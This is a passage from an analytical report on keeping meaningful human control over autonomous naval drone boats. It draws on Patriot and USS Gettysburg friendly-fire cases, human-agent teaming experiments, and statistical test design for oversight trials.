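A good rule for limits is that anyone may tighten them, but only the person who set them, or someone that person has authorized, may loosen them. This is better than the simplest rule, that the higher rank prevails, because a fleet commander who sees one camera feed and orders a boat forward may know less than the operator who has watched it for an hour.

Under this rule, each controller defines a set of allowed actions, and the boat may take only actions in the intersection of those sets. Anyone who tightens a limit removes actions from their own set, with immediate effect. Adding a controller can therefore never widen what the boat may do. It can leave the boat with no permitted action, as in the conflict between staying and withdrawing, so the designer has to specify which instruction overrides the other. Here the withdrawal rule should override the fleet commander's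 instruction, because that rule exists for times when nobody is watching.

It isn't always obvious whether a change tightens a limit. Filming from farther away gives crews more privacy, but an operator may then miss a person in the water. The owner of each limit should state which changes count as tightening, and any other change requires a new decision by the watch commander.

A good reason to let people outside the chain of command call a stop is that they may notice a mistake first. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter, according to the U.S. Navy, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that it narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier strike group first learned something was seriously wrong when its legal adviser noticed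 friendly symbols on what the force had identified as an anti-ship missile, and a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us."

A witness quoted by The Register (2004) tells a similar story about the Patriot air defence system, in which a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the room shouting "Don't shoot!" This is an anecdote rather than an inquiry's finding, but in both cases someone who was not responsible for firing had information that the shooters needed.

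The drawback is that a nervous or mistaken person could paralyse the team. In the strait, anyone in the control room could be allowed to make a boat break off and move to a safe position for five minutes. The watch commander would then have to confirm or lift the stop. If the commander doesn't answer, the boat stays where it is.

### Passing control and handling old orders

During a handover, each boat should have exactly one controller for each function. The outgoing operator names the boats, the orders in force and any unfinished business, such as a skipper who has promised to haul in his nets by three o'clock. The outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming operator has repeated this back and confirmed on the screen. Without such a rule, two people may steer against each other, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did. The two operators on duty should change over at different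 times, so that one of them always knows what has been happening.

Boundaries between operators' areas need a margin. If control switches exactly on the line, a boat drifting back and forth across it will switch operators every few minutes. To prevent this, the receiving operator could take over only once the boat is 200 metres past the line.

Orders can arrive late or in the wrong sequence. Suppose that at 14:02 an operator orders a boat to close in on a vessel, and at 14:04 the watch commander orders it to back off. If the first order arrives second, a boat that obeys whichever order arrived last will close in. Each order should therefore carry its sender, time of issue and expiry time, and the boat should reject an order older than the one it is following.

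The newest order may still be wrong if its sender didn't know about the previous one. Each order can also include the number of the last order its sender had seen. If that number is out of date, the boat follows its current order or its safe default, whichever is more cautious, and shows both people the conflict. Stop orders should be exempt because this check adds a few seconds, and an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an outdated order to advance.

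The authority table for the strait could look like this.

| Controller | Decides | May loosen | May not | If unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet commander | Whether the mission runs; the outer limits, such as the 50-metre minimum for filming | The outer limits, in writing, before a watch | Steer a boat directly | The outer limits stand |
| Mission planner | Normal filming distance; defaults for a lost link; expiry times | Those settings, between watches | Exceed an outer limit | The orders stand until they expire |
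| Watch commander | Whether to block a vessel or leave the watch to help a crew; which operator has which boat | Settings that the planner has marked as adjustable | Exceed an outer limit | An operator may withdraw boats but not block |
| Operator | Whether to warn a vessel | Filming distance for one vessel, down to 50 metres | Block a vessel alone | The other operator takes the boats |
| Supplier | Which faults and software limits to report to the navy | Nothing | Change software during a watch | The crew stops using any function in doubt |

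The supplier wrote much of the software, and its warnings can matter more than any order, even though its row may look short. A 1992 report by US government auditors, reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database, found that a Patriot battery at Dhahran had missed a Scud missile because of a software fault that made its tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. A crew can't compensate for such a fault unless someone tells them to restart the system.

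### Why four checks can be little better than one

An authority table that lists many people can make a decision seem better checked than it is. Suppose four people check a classification and each catches 90 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all four miss an error is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But if all four look at the same faulty data, whatever deceives the first may deceive the others, and the proportion of errors that all four miss can approach 10 per cent, or 1,000 in 10,000.

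Engineers call this a common-cause error. Even a small share of such errors can greatly raise the chance that every checker misses an error. Let c be the share of errors missed by everyone using the same data, and q the chance that a single checker misses one of the rest. The share that all four miss is c + (1 − c)q⁴. If c is 1 per cent and each person still misses 10 per cent overall, q is about 9 per cent and all four miss about 1 per cent of errors, a hundred times the figure for independent checks. Adding a fifth person who looks at the same data would hardly change this result. If one of the four used different data instead, and still caught 90 per cent of errors, the share missed would fall to about 0.11 per cent.

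In the strait, two operators, the watch commander and a legal adviser might all approve an action because the classifier has labelled a wooden boat in fog as debris. Asking the supply ship's lookout, who does not rely on the classifier, would be a better check than asking a fifth person in the control room.

People can put too much trust in reports that agree even when no software is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised the team to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos doesn't explain why the reports agreed, and they may not have had a common cause, but their agreement plainly gave him more confidence than it should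 have.

In April 2003 a similar chain of confirmation led to the death of a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in Iraq. According to the official summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

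The value of the second battery's report depends on how likely that battery was to repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose a battery always recognises a real missile. The second battery's agreement then multiplies the odds of a real missile by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if it repeats a false identification nine times in ten, but by ten if it does so only one time in ten. The summary doesn't give the reason the operators were fooled, but both batteries used the same kind of system, so the multiplier was probably closer to 1.1 than to ten. A display could help by showing the sensor and software behind each confirmation.

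### How the Patriot shootings came about

Patriot units shot down the other friendly aircraft, a British Tornado, on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. Patriot crews fired on 11 targets during the invasion, nine of them enemy missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, traces the two mistakes back through decisions people made years earlier.

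Patriot's problems began in its design. People first operated the system by hand, but over 25 years engineers automated more and more of it, leaving the crew with whatever the software couldn't handle. Hawley found that designers had paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. Its two wrong engagements made up 18 per cent of all its engagements, though they amounted to only about one per 20,500 flights.

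Several operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but later upgrades didn't fully correct this, and the findings weren't incorporated into crews' training or procedures. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors and never checked whether they could. The human-factors profession, to which Hawley belongs, also let others dismiss the problems as training issues to fix later, and mostly nobody fixed them.

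Training instead encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air situation had atrophied. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which considered Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

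Hawley reconstructed this history from documents, interviews and observation, which can't show how much each decision contributed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British inquiry into the Tornado, which gives a more detailed account of one night. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal automatically, didn't respond. The table sets out what each controller could have done.

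| Controller | What they could have done | What the inquiry said about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Those who set the classification criteria | Base them on the missiles Iraq was known to have | The Tornado's descent fitted the broad criteria |
| Aircraft designers and maintainers | Provide a warning for every identification failure; check the equipment after take-off | A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement |
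| Airspace planners | Allow for the Patriot positions when setting return routes | The aircraft might have taken a different route |
| Those who moved the battery to Kuwait | Deliver its communications equipment with it | A wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Those who distributed identification codes | Get the unencrypted codes to the battery | The missing codes made the accident more likely |
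| Authors of the rules of engagement | Demand stronger evidence before firing in self-defence | The rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft |
| Trainers | Teach crews about Iraqi threats and false alarms | The training contributed to the accident |
| Patriot crew | Wait for the flight path to change | The system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |

Some of these findings are stronger than others. The inquiry was certain about the encrypted reply but said only that the route might have been different. The unencrypted codes may have mattered less than they seem to, because the most likely fault in the Tornado was a power failure, which could have disabled both modes.

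Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but the crew couldn't know that. If the track had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide, and Hawley says less than ten seconds, perhaps because they start counting at different moments. A minute might have allowed a call to headquarters through the neighbouring battery's radio relay, but ten seconds would not. In either case, the people who wrote the firing rules had months to consider when a crew should wait.

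Command over the airspace was also divided. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while a land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriot units. Liaison officers connected the two. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for better liaison and airspace coordination between them.

The two shootings suggest different remedies, because moving the decision to fire up to a command centre helps only if the people there have better or different data. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a good connection to its headquarters, so connecting every battery and letting a better-informed centre decide seems a natural remedy. In the F/A-18's case, the command centre was connected and gave the order to fire.

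The Army later tried a new fire coordination centre that would take over firing decisions. In tests in 2006, Hawley's team still saw friendly aircraft shot down far too often in simulation, along with lost connections and tracks that the system had matched wrongly. The test unit was poorly trained, so it is hard to judge the centre itself, but the new layer of command didn't solve the problem on its own.

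### When one system acts on another's output

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis warships were poorly linked. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", the board wrote, though people tended to assume that these systems routinely shared and matched their tracks. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery from its own coalition that its side had mistaken for an enemy missile site.

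Better connections also create a risk that software will count the same observation more than once. Suppose one of the boats labels a vessel suspicious and sends the track to an allied ship. The ship's software sends the label back as the ship's own, and the boat's software counts it as new evidence. If the boat's software starts at even odds and doubles them with each supposed confirmation, it reaches 16 to 1, or 94 per cent confidence, after four rounds, even though nobody has looked at the vessel again. To prevent this, each label should carry the identity of the sensor it came from, and the software should count each observation only once.

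Machines can also react to each other's movements. An allied navy's drone boat may approach unknown vessels to identify them, while one of the team's boats backs away from anything that approaches. The allied boat could then chase the team's boat into the fishing ground even though both are following their orders. The two navies therefore need to agree which boat gives way, test the boats together, and name one person in both authority tables who can separate them.

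### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an accident, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread so widely that nobody bears it. Van Diggelen and colleagues write in 2023 that it may sometimes be impossible to attribute moral responsibility to one person. They add in 2024 that indirect control gives people more opportunity to evade moral responsibility.

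The official response to the Tornado shootdown illustrates this. US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that nobody had been charged or disciplined. Caplin (2004), the defence minister, told the British parliament that no single cause was to blame. The F/A-18 case also ended without discipline, and the pilot's father told The Washington Post that he didn't hold the operators responsible.

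It may well have been right not to punish the crews, who had largely done what the Army trained them to do. But that doesn't establish who should have acted earlier, most clearly on the identification equipment. The equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that the problem never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Many people knew about it, but apparently nobody had both the duty and the means to fix it.

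One proposed answer is command responsibility, which in international criminal law makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. An honest mistake is usually not a crime, so for accidents armed forces rely on the broader custom that commanders answer for what their units do. Ramos immediately told his commander that the order to fire had been his decision and his responsibility. After the Gettysburg incident, investigators judged the commanding officer's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The Navy had relieved him of his post the month after the shooting.

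Holding the commander responsible for the system's failures ensures that somebody answers for them, and gives commanders a strong reason to ask about faults before they sail. But it can also make the commander a scapegoat for other people's mistakes. For example, a watch commander can't discover from the control room that a supplier trained the classifier without pictures of fog.

Decision records address part of this problem. They list who made each important choice, what they knew, which alternatives they rejected, and whom they told. A good record of the Patriot tests would have shown who learned of the misclassifications and who decided what to tell crews about them. But people who expect blame may write to protect themselves, and an important entry can be hard to find in a log with thousands of automatic ones.

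When a fault is known and nobody acts on it, naming an owner for each limit is the more useful remedy. The owner keeps the limit up to date, has the authority to change it, and must warn everyone who relies on it if it stops working. An owner of the identification problem could have been required either to get it repaired or to tell airspace planners to keep aircraft away from the batteries. This works only if the owner has a budget or direct access to someone who does. Naming owners also leaves gaps between limits, such as the conflict between the rule to keep four boats in the lane and the rule to withdraw them, and the fleet commander should be responsible for those.

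### Is agency shared with the machine?

All of these remedies are meant to identify a responsible person. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that treating people and tools as separate is too simple. She defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act, and holds that when people work with AI, agency is distributed between them. It arises from their interaction and can't be understood by looking at either alone. Some ways of working with AI leave people more room to make choices than others do.

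Bode objects to the common military practice of listing what people do best and what machines do best, then dividing the work accordingly. Handing a task to a machine also changes the tasks left to people. If software narrows 200 vessels to three suspicious ones, the operator still decides which to warn. But the software has already ruled out the other 197, and an operator under pressure is likely to trust its selection.

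This describes the operator's position better than calling her the sole decision-maker, but it is harder to accept as an account of responsibility. A machine can't explain itself to a fishing crew, compensate them or resolve to do better, so if it were given a share of the responsibility, nobody would bear that share. The TNO definition also rules out a machine making the moral decision.

Bode herself points out that people design AI systems and build their own values into them, so much of what looks like the machine's agency goes back to earlier human choices. A designer can therefore accept that the software shapes the operator's decision and still look for the person who shaped the software. The operator never saw the other 197 vessels, so the decision to leave them alone belonged to whoever set the threshold for "suspicious". The authority table should list an owner for that threshold.

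## Testing whether people are in control

A navy can make someone responsible for every limit and still not know whether the crew can control the boats. Someone may have chosen the threshold for "suspicious" carefully, but only a test will show whether operators notice when the classifier leaves out a vessel they needed to see. The designer has to write a requirement before the test, and it must be one that a crew could fail to meet.

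Boardman and McNeish describe a requirement as an unambiguous, testable statement that a product must satisfy before the customer accepts it. "People must have meaningful human control" is too vague to qualify. The HFM-330 group therefore drafted sample requirements for each of NATO's six dimensions of control.

### From six dimensions to requirements

The table paraphrases the group's requirements and adds a possible test of each for the strait.

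| Dimension | What the system must provide to trained people | A test in the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Sufficient freedom to influence what the system does | Count the options an operator could really carry out when a vessel nears the lane |
| Ability to change behaviour | Sufficient functions for changing the system's behaviour, and ways to constrain its effects | Repeat one approach with opposite orders and compare where the boat ends up |
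| Time | Sufficient time to understand, predict, decide and act | Time the crew from alert to order while the operator is busy with another boat |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a sufficiently accurate picture of the present, and of any later period without supervision | Pause the exercise, blank the screens and ask which vessels have nets out |
| Understanding of the system | Information for a sufficiently accurate picture of the system's state | Freeze one camera image and see whether anyone notices |
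| Ability to predict | Information for sufficiently accurate predictions of behaviour in given conditions; realistic training environments | Have the planner write down what each boat will do before the run |

The group put phrases such as "sufficient time" in brackets to show where each project has to supply its own measurable criterion, because no single figure would suit every system. Ninety seconds may be plenty of time for moving a camera mast but far too little for deciding whether to block a vessel.

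A project for the strait might fill two of the blanks as follows. The figures are illustrative, and exercises would have to correct them.

- Time: the system shall alert the crew at least 180 seconds before the last moment at which an order to block a vessel could take effect. Trained crews shall send their decision within that time in at least 95 per cent of runs, including runs in which the operator is busy with another boat.
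- Prediction: before a watch, a trained planner shall correctly state what a boat will do in at least 90 per cent of situations that the planner has not seen before. A wrong answer about whether the boat will approach another vessel fails the test outright.

The 180-second limit comes from the time budget for an escalation. The requirement also has to specify how often crews must meet it, because a crew that takes 180 seconds on average will be too late in roughly half its runs.

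In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, the number of selectable actions affected how responsible participants held the overseer and how accurate the decisions were. But accuracy did not differ significantly among the conditions that offered more than one action. To assess freedom of choice, testers should therefore first check that the operator has at least one real alternative. Counting the buttons on the screen is not enough, because an operator who can only approve a manoeuvre or let the supply ship be hit has hardly any choice, even with two buttons.

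A high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on another, since an operator who understands everything but has no time can't change the outcome. A crew can also score well on all six dimensions and still fall short on at least one in many runs. If each condition holds in 95 per cent of runs, and the lapses are unrelated, all six hold together in only 74 per cent (0.95⁶). The testers should therefore also report how often all six conditions held in the same run.

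The sample requirements refer throughout to an "appropriately trained" person, so the people in the test need the same training as the crews who will use the boats. An engineer who helped build the classifier will predict its mistakes far better than a sailor after a two-week course. The requirements cover only whether the technology can support control, so a boat could meet all of them and still go to sea with an exhausted crew that has no rule about who may order the boat to turn.

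### What official policy leaves to the tester

Official policy describes human control in words and gives testers no number to measure against. The US directive demands "appropriate" human judgment, and the British policy that van Diggelen and colleagues quote in their 2024 paper refers to an "appropriate form of human involvement". Someone therefore has to decide what is appropriate for six boats in a strait before a tester can check it.

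Boardman and McNeish give more practical advice, although their paper is research sponsored by the Ministry of Defence, not British policy. Their list of checks before use includes legal and ethical review, an assessment of possible bias, and acceptance tests of the system alone and combined with others. They expect many of these tests to involve real users, live or in simulation, and to measure both the users and the system. They also want project managers to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in its own right, and to use usability test results to assess and reduce it. For the boats, the risk register would then include operators approving without looking, as well as engine failure.

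The customer and the developer should agree on the figures in writing before the trial. If crews turn out to need 200 seconds and nobody has fixed a limit, both sides will be tempted to decide that 200 seconds was always acceptable.

### Three measures that can disagree

Requirements for each dimension specify which conditions to check. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues propose three broader measures for comparing team designs in the laboratory, where a failure harms nobody.

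Experienced control is how far people feel in control when they work with the machine. Researchers can measure it with questionnaires and interviews.

Decision-makers have moral ability if they have enough expertise, time and situation awareness to make the right decisions and understand their moral implications. This depends on what their screens show them if they have real-time control, and on how accurately they can predict the moral context if they have prior control.

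The values evaluation checks whether the team's behaviour matches people's moral values. Nobody can measure those values directly, so the chapter suggests asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

The results can conflict. If a boat's camera has frozen on a picture of calm water, its operator may feel fully in control while a swimmer drifts towards the propeller, so experienced control is high but moral ability is low. The reverse can happen to a planner whose predictions are nearly always right but who becomes uneasy when a boat is out of sight. The eight soldiers in TNO's virtual mission became uneasy in the same way when they couldn't see their robots. On a quiet watch, the boats may do nothing anyone objects to, even if nobody could have stopped them.

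Answers to the values questions also depend on who gives them. An operator may be satisfied with a manoeuvre that made a skipper lose his nets, so the testers should ask skippers the same questions.

Moral ability should matter most in deciding whether to field a team, because without it people can't prevent harm they would want to prevent. A low score for experienced control is still a useful warning, since people who feel they have no influence may stop trying to use it.

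### Experiments that compare team designs

TNO tried an early version of these measures in a hospital simulation. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to sort patients during a pandemic, when there were too few beds. They sent each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. They did this first alone and then with software in three team designs, with a new set of patients each time:

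1. The software gave advice and the person made every decision.
2. The software divided the patients between itself and the person, who could change the division.
3. The software made every decision according to values the person had stated beforehand, and the person could only watch.

The professionals thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards. Five of the seven ranked the advisory design first, mainly because they felt in complete control of the decisions. Six ranked the autonomous design last, and the seventh liked it only if a person could overrule the software. When the work was divided between them and the software, many struggled to keep an overview, because the software filled beds they were counting on for their own patients.

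None of the professionals felt that stating their values beforehand had given them control, even though some noticed that the software was following those values. They also felt least responsible for the patients in the autonomous design. These results are a reason for caution about relying on prior control, but the experiment tested a very weak form of it. The professionals answered questions about four characteristics: age, profession, gender and family situation. Each answer moved a patient's score up or down by 0.25, while symptom severity counted for one to three points. Unlike the planner in the strait, they couldn't write rules, try them out or set a limit. They also worked with the designs in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have influenced their rankings.

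A less obvious problem with the advisory design was that the professionals thought the software's advice represented what doctors generally decide. Many changed their minds when it disagreed with them, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from the choices of ten non-experts who had sorted the same patients without any limit on beds. The professionals felt most in control in this design, even though they misunderstood what the advice was worth.

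TNO repeated the comparison in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical background. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*. Participants again began alone, but then worked with the three designs in random order. The researchers measured how much control participants felt they had, how often decisions complied with the triage guidelines, and whether decisions matched the participants' own values. As in the 2021 paper, they measured compliance with the guidelines in place of moral ability.

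According to the abstract, participants "were able to exercise more control" when the software advised them or shared the work. In the detailed results, however, participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, and neither did their satisfaction with the decisions. They did feel less moral burden when the software decided everything.

Compliance with the guidelines did differ between conditions. It was highest when the person and the software divided the patients between them, and next highest when the software advised. It was lowest when people worked alone, though not significantly lower than when the software worked autonomously. Across all conditions, 54 per cent of decisions complied.

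People working alone controlled every decision, yet they complied with the rules least. Compliance therefore can't be used as a measure of control, because it also depends on how good the decision-maker is at the task. Practice may explain part of the difference, since everyone worked alone first. Van den Bosch and colleagues also call compliance a weak measure, because a team can follow the rules by coincidence.

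Another weakness of the scoring was that an experienced ambulance nurse judged in advance which decisions complied with the guidelines for each patient, without knowing how many beds would be free. A participant who sent a fairly fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive care bed would have been marked as breaking the guidelines, even if this helped more patients. Testers in the strait would make the same mistake if they marked each warning separately, without considering that an operator might let one vessel pass to keep a boat free for a more dangerous one.

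The third measure failed altogether. The researchers scored each decision from −1 to +1 according to whether it matched the participant's stated values, and the averages were close to zero in every design. They attribute this to their method, which asked abstract questions about matters such as age and marital status rather than having people choose in realistic cases. In a test for the boats, commanders should decide concrete cases beforehand, such as whether to block a boat with its nets out, so that the team's behaviour can be compared with those decisions.

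*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a larger comparison, in which 72 participants fought simulated fires with a more autonomous and a less autonomous agent. The agents allocated decisions to themselves or to the participant. Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, agreed with it more, and had more meaningful human control when working with it.

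These results support keeping people directly involved in moral decisions when possible. They have little bearing on a boat that has lost its link, because a design that depends on asking a person can't work then.

Recent military trials add little to the comparison. The F-22 test was a demonstration with undisclosed tasks, and van Tuijn and colleagues' small study comparing automation levels for uncrewed boats did not measure errors or awareness.

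### A test plan for prior and real-time control

A trial that puts an operator in front of a screen and waits for problems tests only real-time control. The planner's work needs a separate test that begins before the boats move. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2024) consider anticipatory awareness and system understanding essential for prior control, but say that researchers understand both far less well than situation awareness. Testers will therefore have to develop some of the methods themselves.

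One way to test control is to score the planner's foresight and understanding of the system separately. The planner writes the orders and lists the situations they should cover. Someone else then writes 20 situations, preferably with help from a local skipper. Before each run, the testers describe the situation to the planner, who predicts what the boat will do. Suppose the orders cover 16 of the situations and the planner predicts the boat's behaviour correctly in 15. Broader limits or more advice from local people would address the four gaps, while better training or a simpler boat would address the five wrong predictions. A single score for whether the runs ended safely would not separate the two problems.

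The testers then plant events that the crew doesn't expect.

| Planted event | Whose control it tests | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels a wooden boat in fog as debris | Operators | An operator notices before any uncrewed boat comes within 100 metres |
| A sailing race crosses the patrol area | Planner | The orders keep the boats clear, even if the planner never thought of a race |
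| The link fails while a boat is blocking a vessel | Planner and operators | The boat backs away as the planner predicted, and the operators know what it is doing |
| An old order to close in arrives after a newer order to back off | Operator and watch commander | The boat keeps backing off, and both people see the conflict |
| Two vessels need a decision from the commander within a minute | Watch commander | The commander decides both in time or pulls the boats back |
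| Someone outside the chain of command calls a stop | Whole control room | The boat moves to a safe position without an argument about rank |

Tests need planted faults because people may not reveal on their own that they have missed something. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis from Radboud University, participants sorted patients with either a biased or an unbiased software agent, which gave advice without explanations. Those working with the biased agent did not correct for the bias. If the researchers hadn't planted it, they might have concluded from a smooth session that the team was working well.

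Most approaches in a trial should contain no fault. An operator who knows that every approach contains a fault will search more intently than anyone can keep up through an eight-hour watch. Fault-free approaches also show how often operators raise false alarms. An operator who stops every boat at the slightest doubt will catch every planted fault but leave the lane unguarded. Testers should therefore report the proportion of faults operators caught and the proportion of sound actions they stopped. They should also plant some faults in the last hour, when the crew is tired.

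The paired test in the table of dimensions checks whether a person's decision makes any difference. Testers run the same approach twice in simulation, with the commander ordering the boat to block the vessel in one run and to hold off in the other. If the boat ends up in the same place both times, then even with a good screen, the commander has only nominal control.

It is also useful to compare the team with the person alone and the machine alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) notes that once a team is in use, nobody observes what either would have done alone. To find out, someone has to replay the task, which takes expert time or computing. The paper reanalysed six clinical settings and found none in which people working with AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In a coding benchmark, the combination did better than both.

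For the strait, a second crew could handle recorded approaches without the classifier, and the simulated boats could handle them without a crew. There won't be time to replay every approach. The paper proposes giving each task a probability that a person will replay it alone and another that the machine will, so that more effort goes to the comparison that is harder to settle. In the paper's evaluation, this worked best when one comparison was clearly harder than the other, but it could do worse than an existing method when they were about equally hard.

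A navy should not automatically choose whichever arrangement scores best. If the boats classify vessels more accurately without operators, that is a reason to stop operators from correcting routine labels, but it does not justify letting the boats decide whether to block a fishing crew. The TNO definition reserves that decision for a person.

### How many runs are enough

Small trials can easily give false comfort. Suppose a crew completes eight independent runs without losing control once. If the true failure rate per run is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

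p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight runs, p is 31 per cent, so the crew might lose control in almost a third of all runs and still have produced this perfect record. A crew that loses control once in 20 runs would complete eight runs without losing control about two times in three.

Solving the same equation for n gives 59 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent, the limit in the illustrative time requirement. Showing that the rate is at most 1 per cent takes 299 such runs, or about 100 hours at 20 minutes each.

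A test that allows no failures in 299 runs has a 78 per cent chance of rejecting a crew whose true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level. Testers who want to allow one failure and still claim a rate of at most 1 per cent need 473 runs. They have to choose between these rules before testing, because a tester who adds runs after every failure until the figures look acceptable can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

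The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If ten operators complete 30 runs each, their results will tend to cluster, since an operator who misunderstands the veto window will misunderstand it every time. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per operator and r is the correlation between one operator's runs. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs count as only about 77 independent runs, and a perfect record supports a limit of about 4 per cent rather than 1 per cent. It is therefore better to recruit more operators than to have the same ones do more runs.

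The rarer the faults, the more approaches testers must run. If they plant a classifier fault in one approach out of ten, they need 590 approaches to see 59 faults. This is practical only if each watch in the simulator contains dozens of approaches.

Comparing two designs takes even more runs than testing one. Testers need roughly 430 independent runs of each design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 95 and 90 per cent. Experiments with seven or 21 people can reveal large differences, but they can also miss differences that matter at sea.

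Small trials are still worth running early. If a confusing screen makes half of all operators press the wrong button, a trial with eight operators will almost certainly reveal it. It makes sense to start with a handful of people to find common problems, then use hundreds of simulated runs to test the few decisions that could kill someone, and finally run some live trials to check that the simulator resembles conditions at sea. Even then, the calculated limit applies only to the mix of situations in the test, and an adversary will try to change that mix.

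### The objection that control cannot be measured

Critics of meaningful human control can accept these calculations and still argue that a figure such as "180 seconds" measures time rather than control. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that some scholars expect the vague terms in the concept's definitions to cause endless debate about what counts as an informed decision, sufficient information or proper training. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a given system has enough control in a given situation.

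Van den Bosch and colleagues reply that people can define these terms only by studying a particular team doing a particular task, where "sufficient information" can mean knowing whether a vessel has its nets out. The blanks in the HFM-330 requirements reflect the same approach. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that human control serves a higher moral purpose only when people define it by specific, measurable criteria.

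The reply works well against the claim that tests are useless. If operators miss half the planted faults, or a planner can't say what a boat will do when its link fails, they lack something that any reasonable account of control requires, and people can see this without agreeing on a complete definition.

Certificates are harder to defend, because passing every test shows only that testers found no lack of control in the situations they tried. The failure of TNO's own values measure also shows how easily a plausible test can measure nothing. Choosing the thresholds is also a moral decision. Setting a 5 per cent limit on late decisions means accepting that one vessel in 20 may get an answer too late. An admiral may think this reasonable for warnings but unacceptable for blocking, and a fishing community may disagree about both. The test report should therefore state who chose each threshold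 and why, so that others can challenge the reasons.

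## Keeping control after the system is fielded

A trial tests particular crews using one version of the boats in particular waters. Once the boats enter service, the navy posts operators to other jobs, the supplier sends updates, and the fishing fleet moves with the season. These changes can reduce people's control without anyone intending it. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the team at sea with the team that passed the trial, starting on the first day of service.

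### Training, rehearsal and the check before each watch

Operators, planners and commanders need different training. Operators practise stopping a boat, steering it by hand and spotting labels that don't match the picture. Planners practise predicting what a boat will do under a draft order. Commanders learn what the boats can't detect, and practise turning down a mission that is bad only for the fishing crews. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The services must also review that training periodically, taking account of what an adversary might do to the system.

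Learning to use a machine can be much quicker than learning to control it. According to the headline of Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, new Ukrainian AI drones require only 30 minutes of training. That may be enough to launch a drone and mark a target, but an operator needs experience of the software's mistakes to predict what it will do when smoke hides the target.

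In a rehearsal, the crew runs the next day's orders in the simulator with a planted fault, such as a lost link. Before the run, every crew member writes down what they expect the boats to do, whereas in the trials only the planner did. If the planner expects a boat to back away and the operator expects it to stop, they can settle the disagreement before the mission.

Just before the watch, the watch commander compares the conditions with those in the trials. The figures here are invented.

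| Condition | Range in the trials | This morning |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels in the patrol area | Up to 25 | 40, because the season has opened |
| Visibility | More than 2 km | 3 km |
| Boats per operator | Up to 3 | 3 |
| Classifier version | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Link failures | Up to 2 an hour | 1 an hour |

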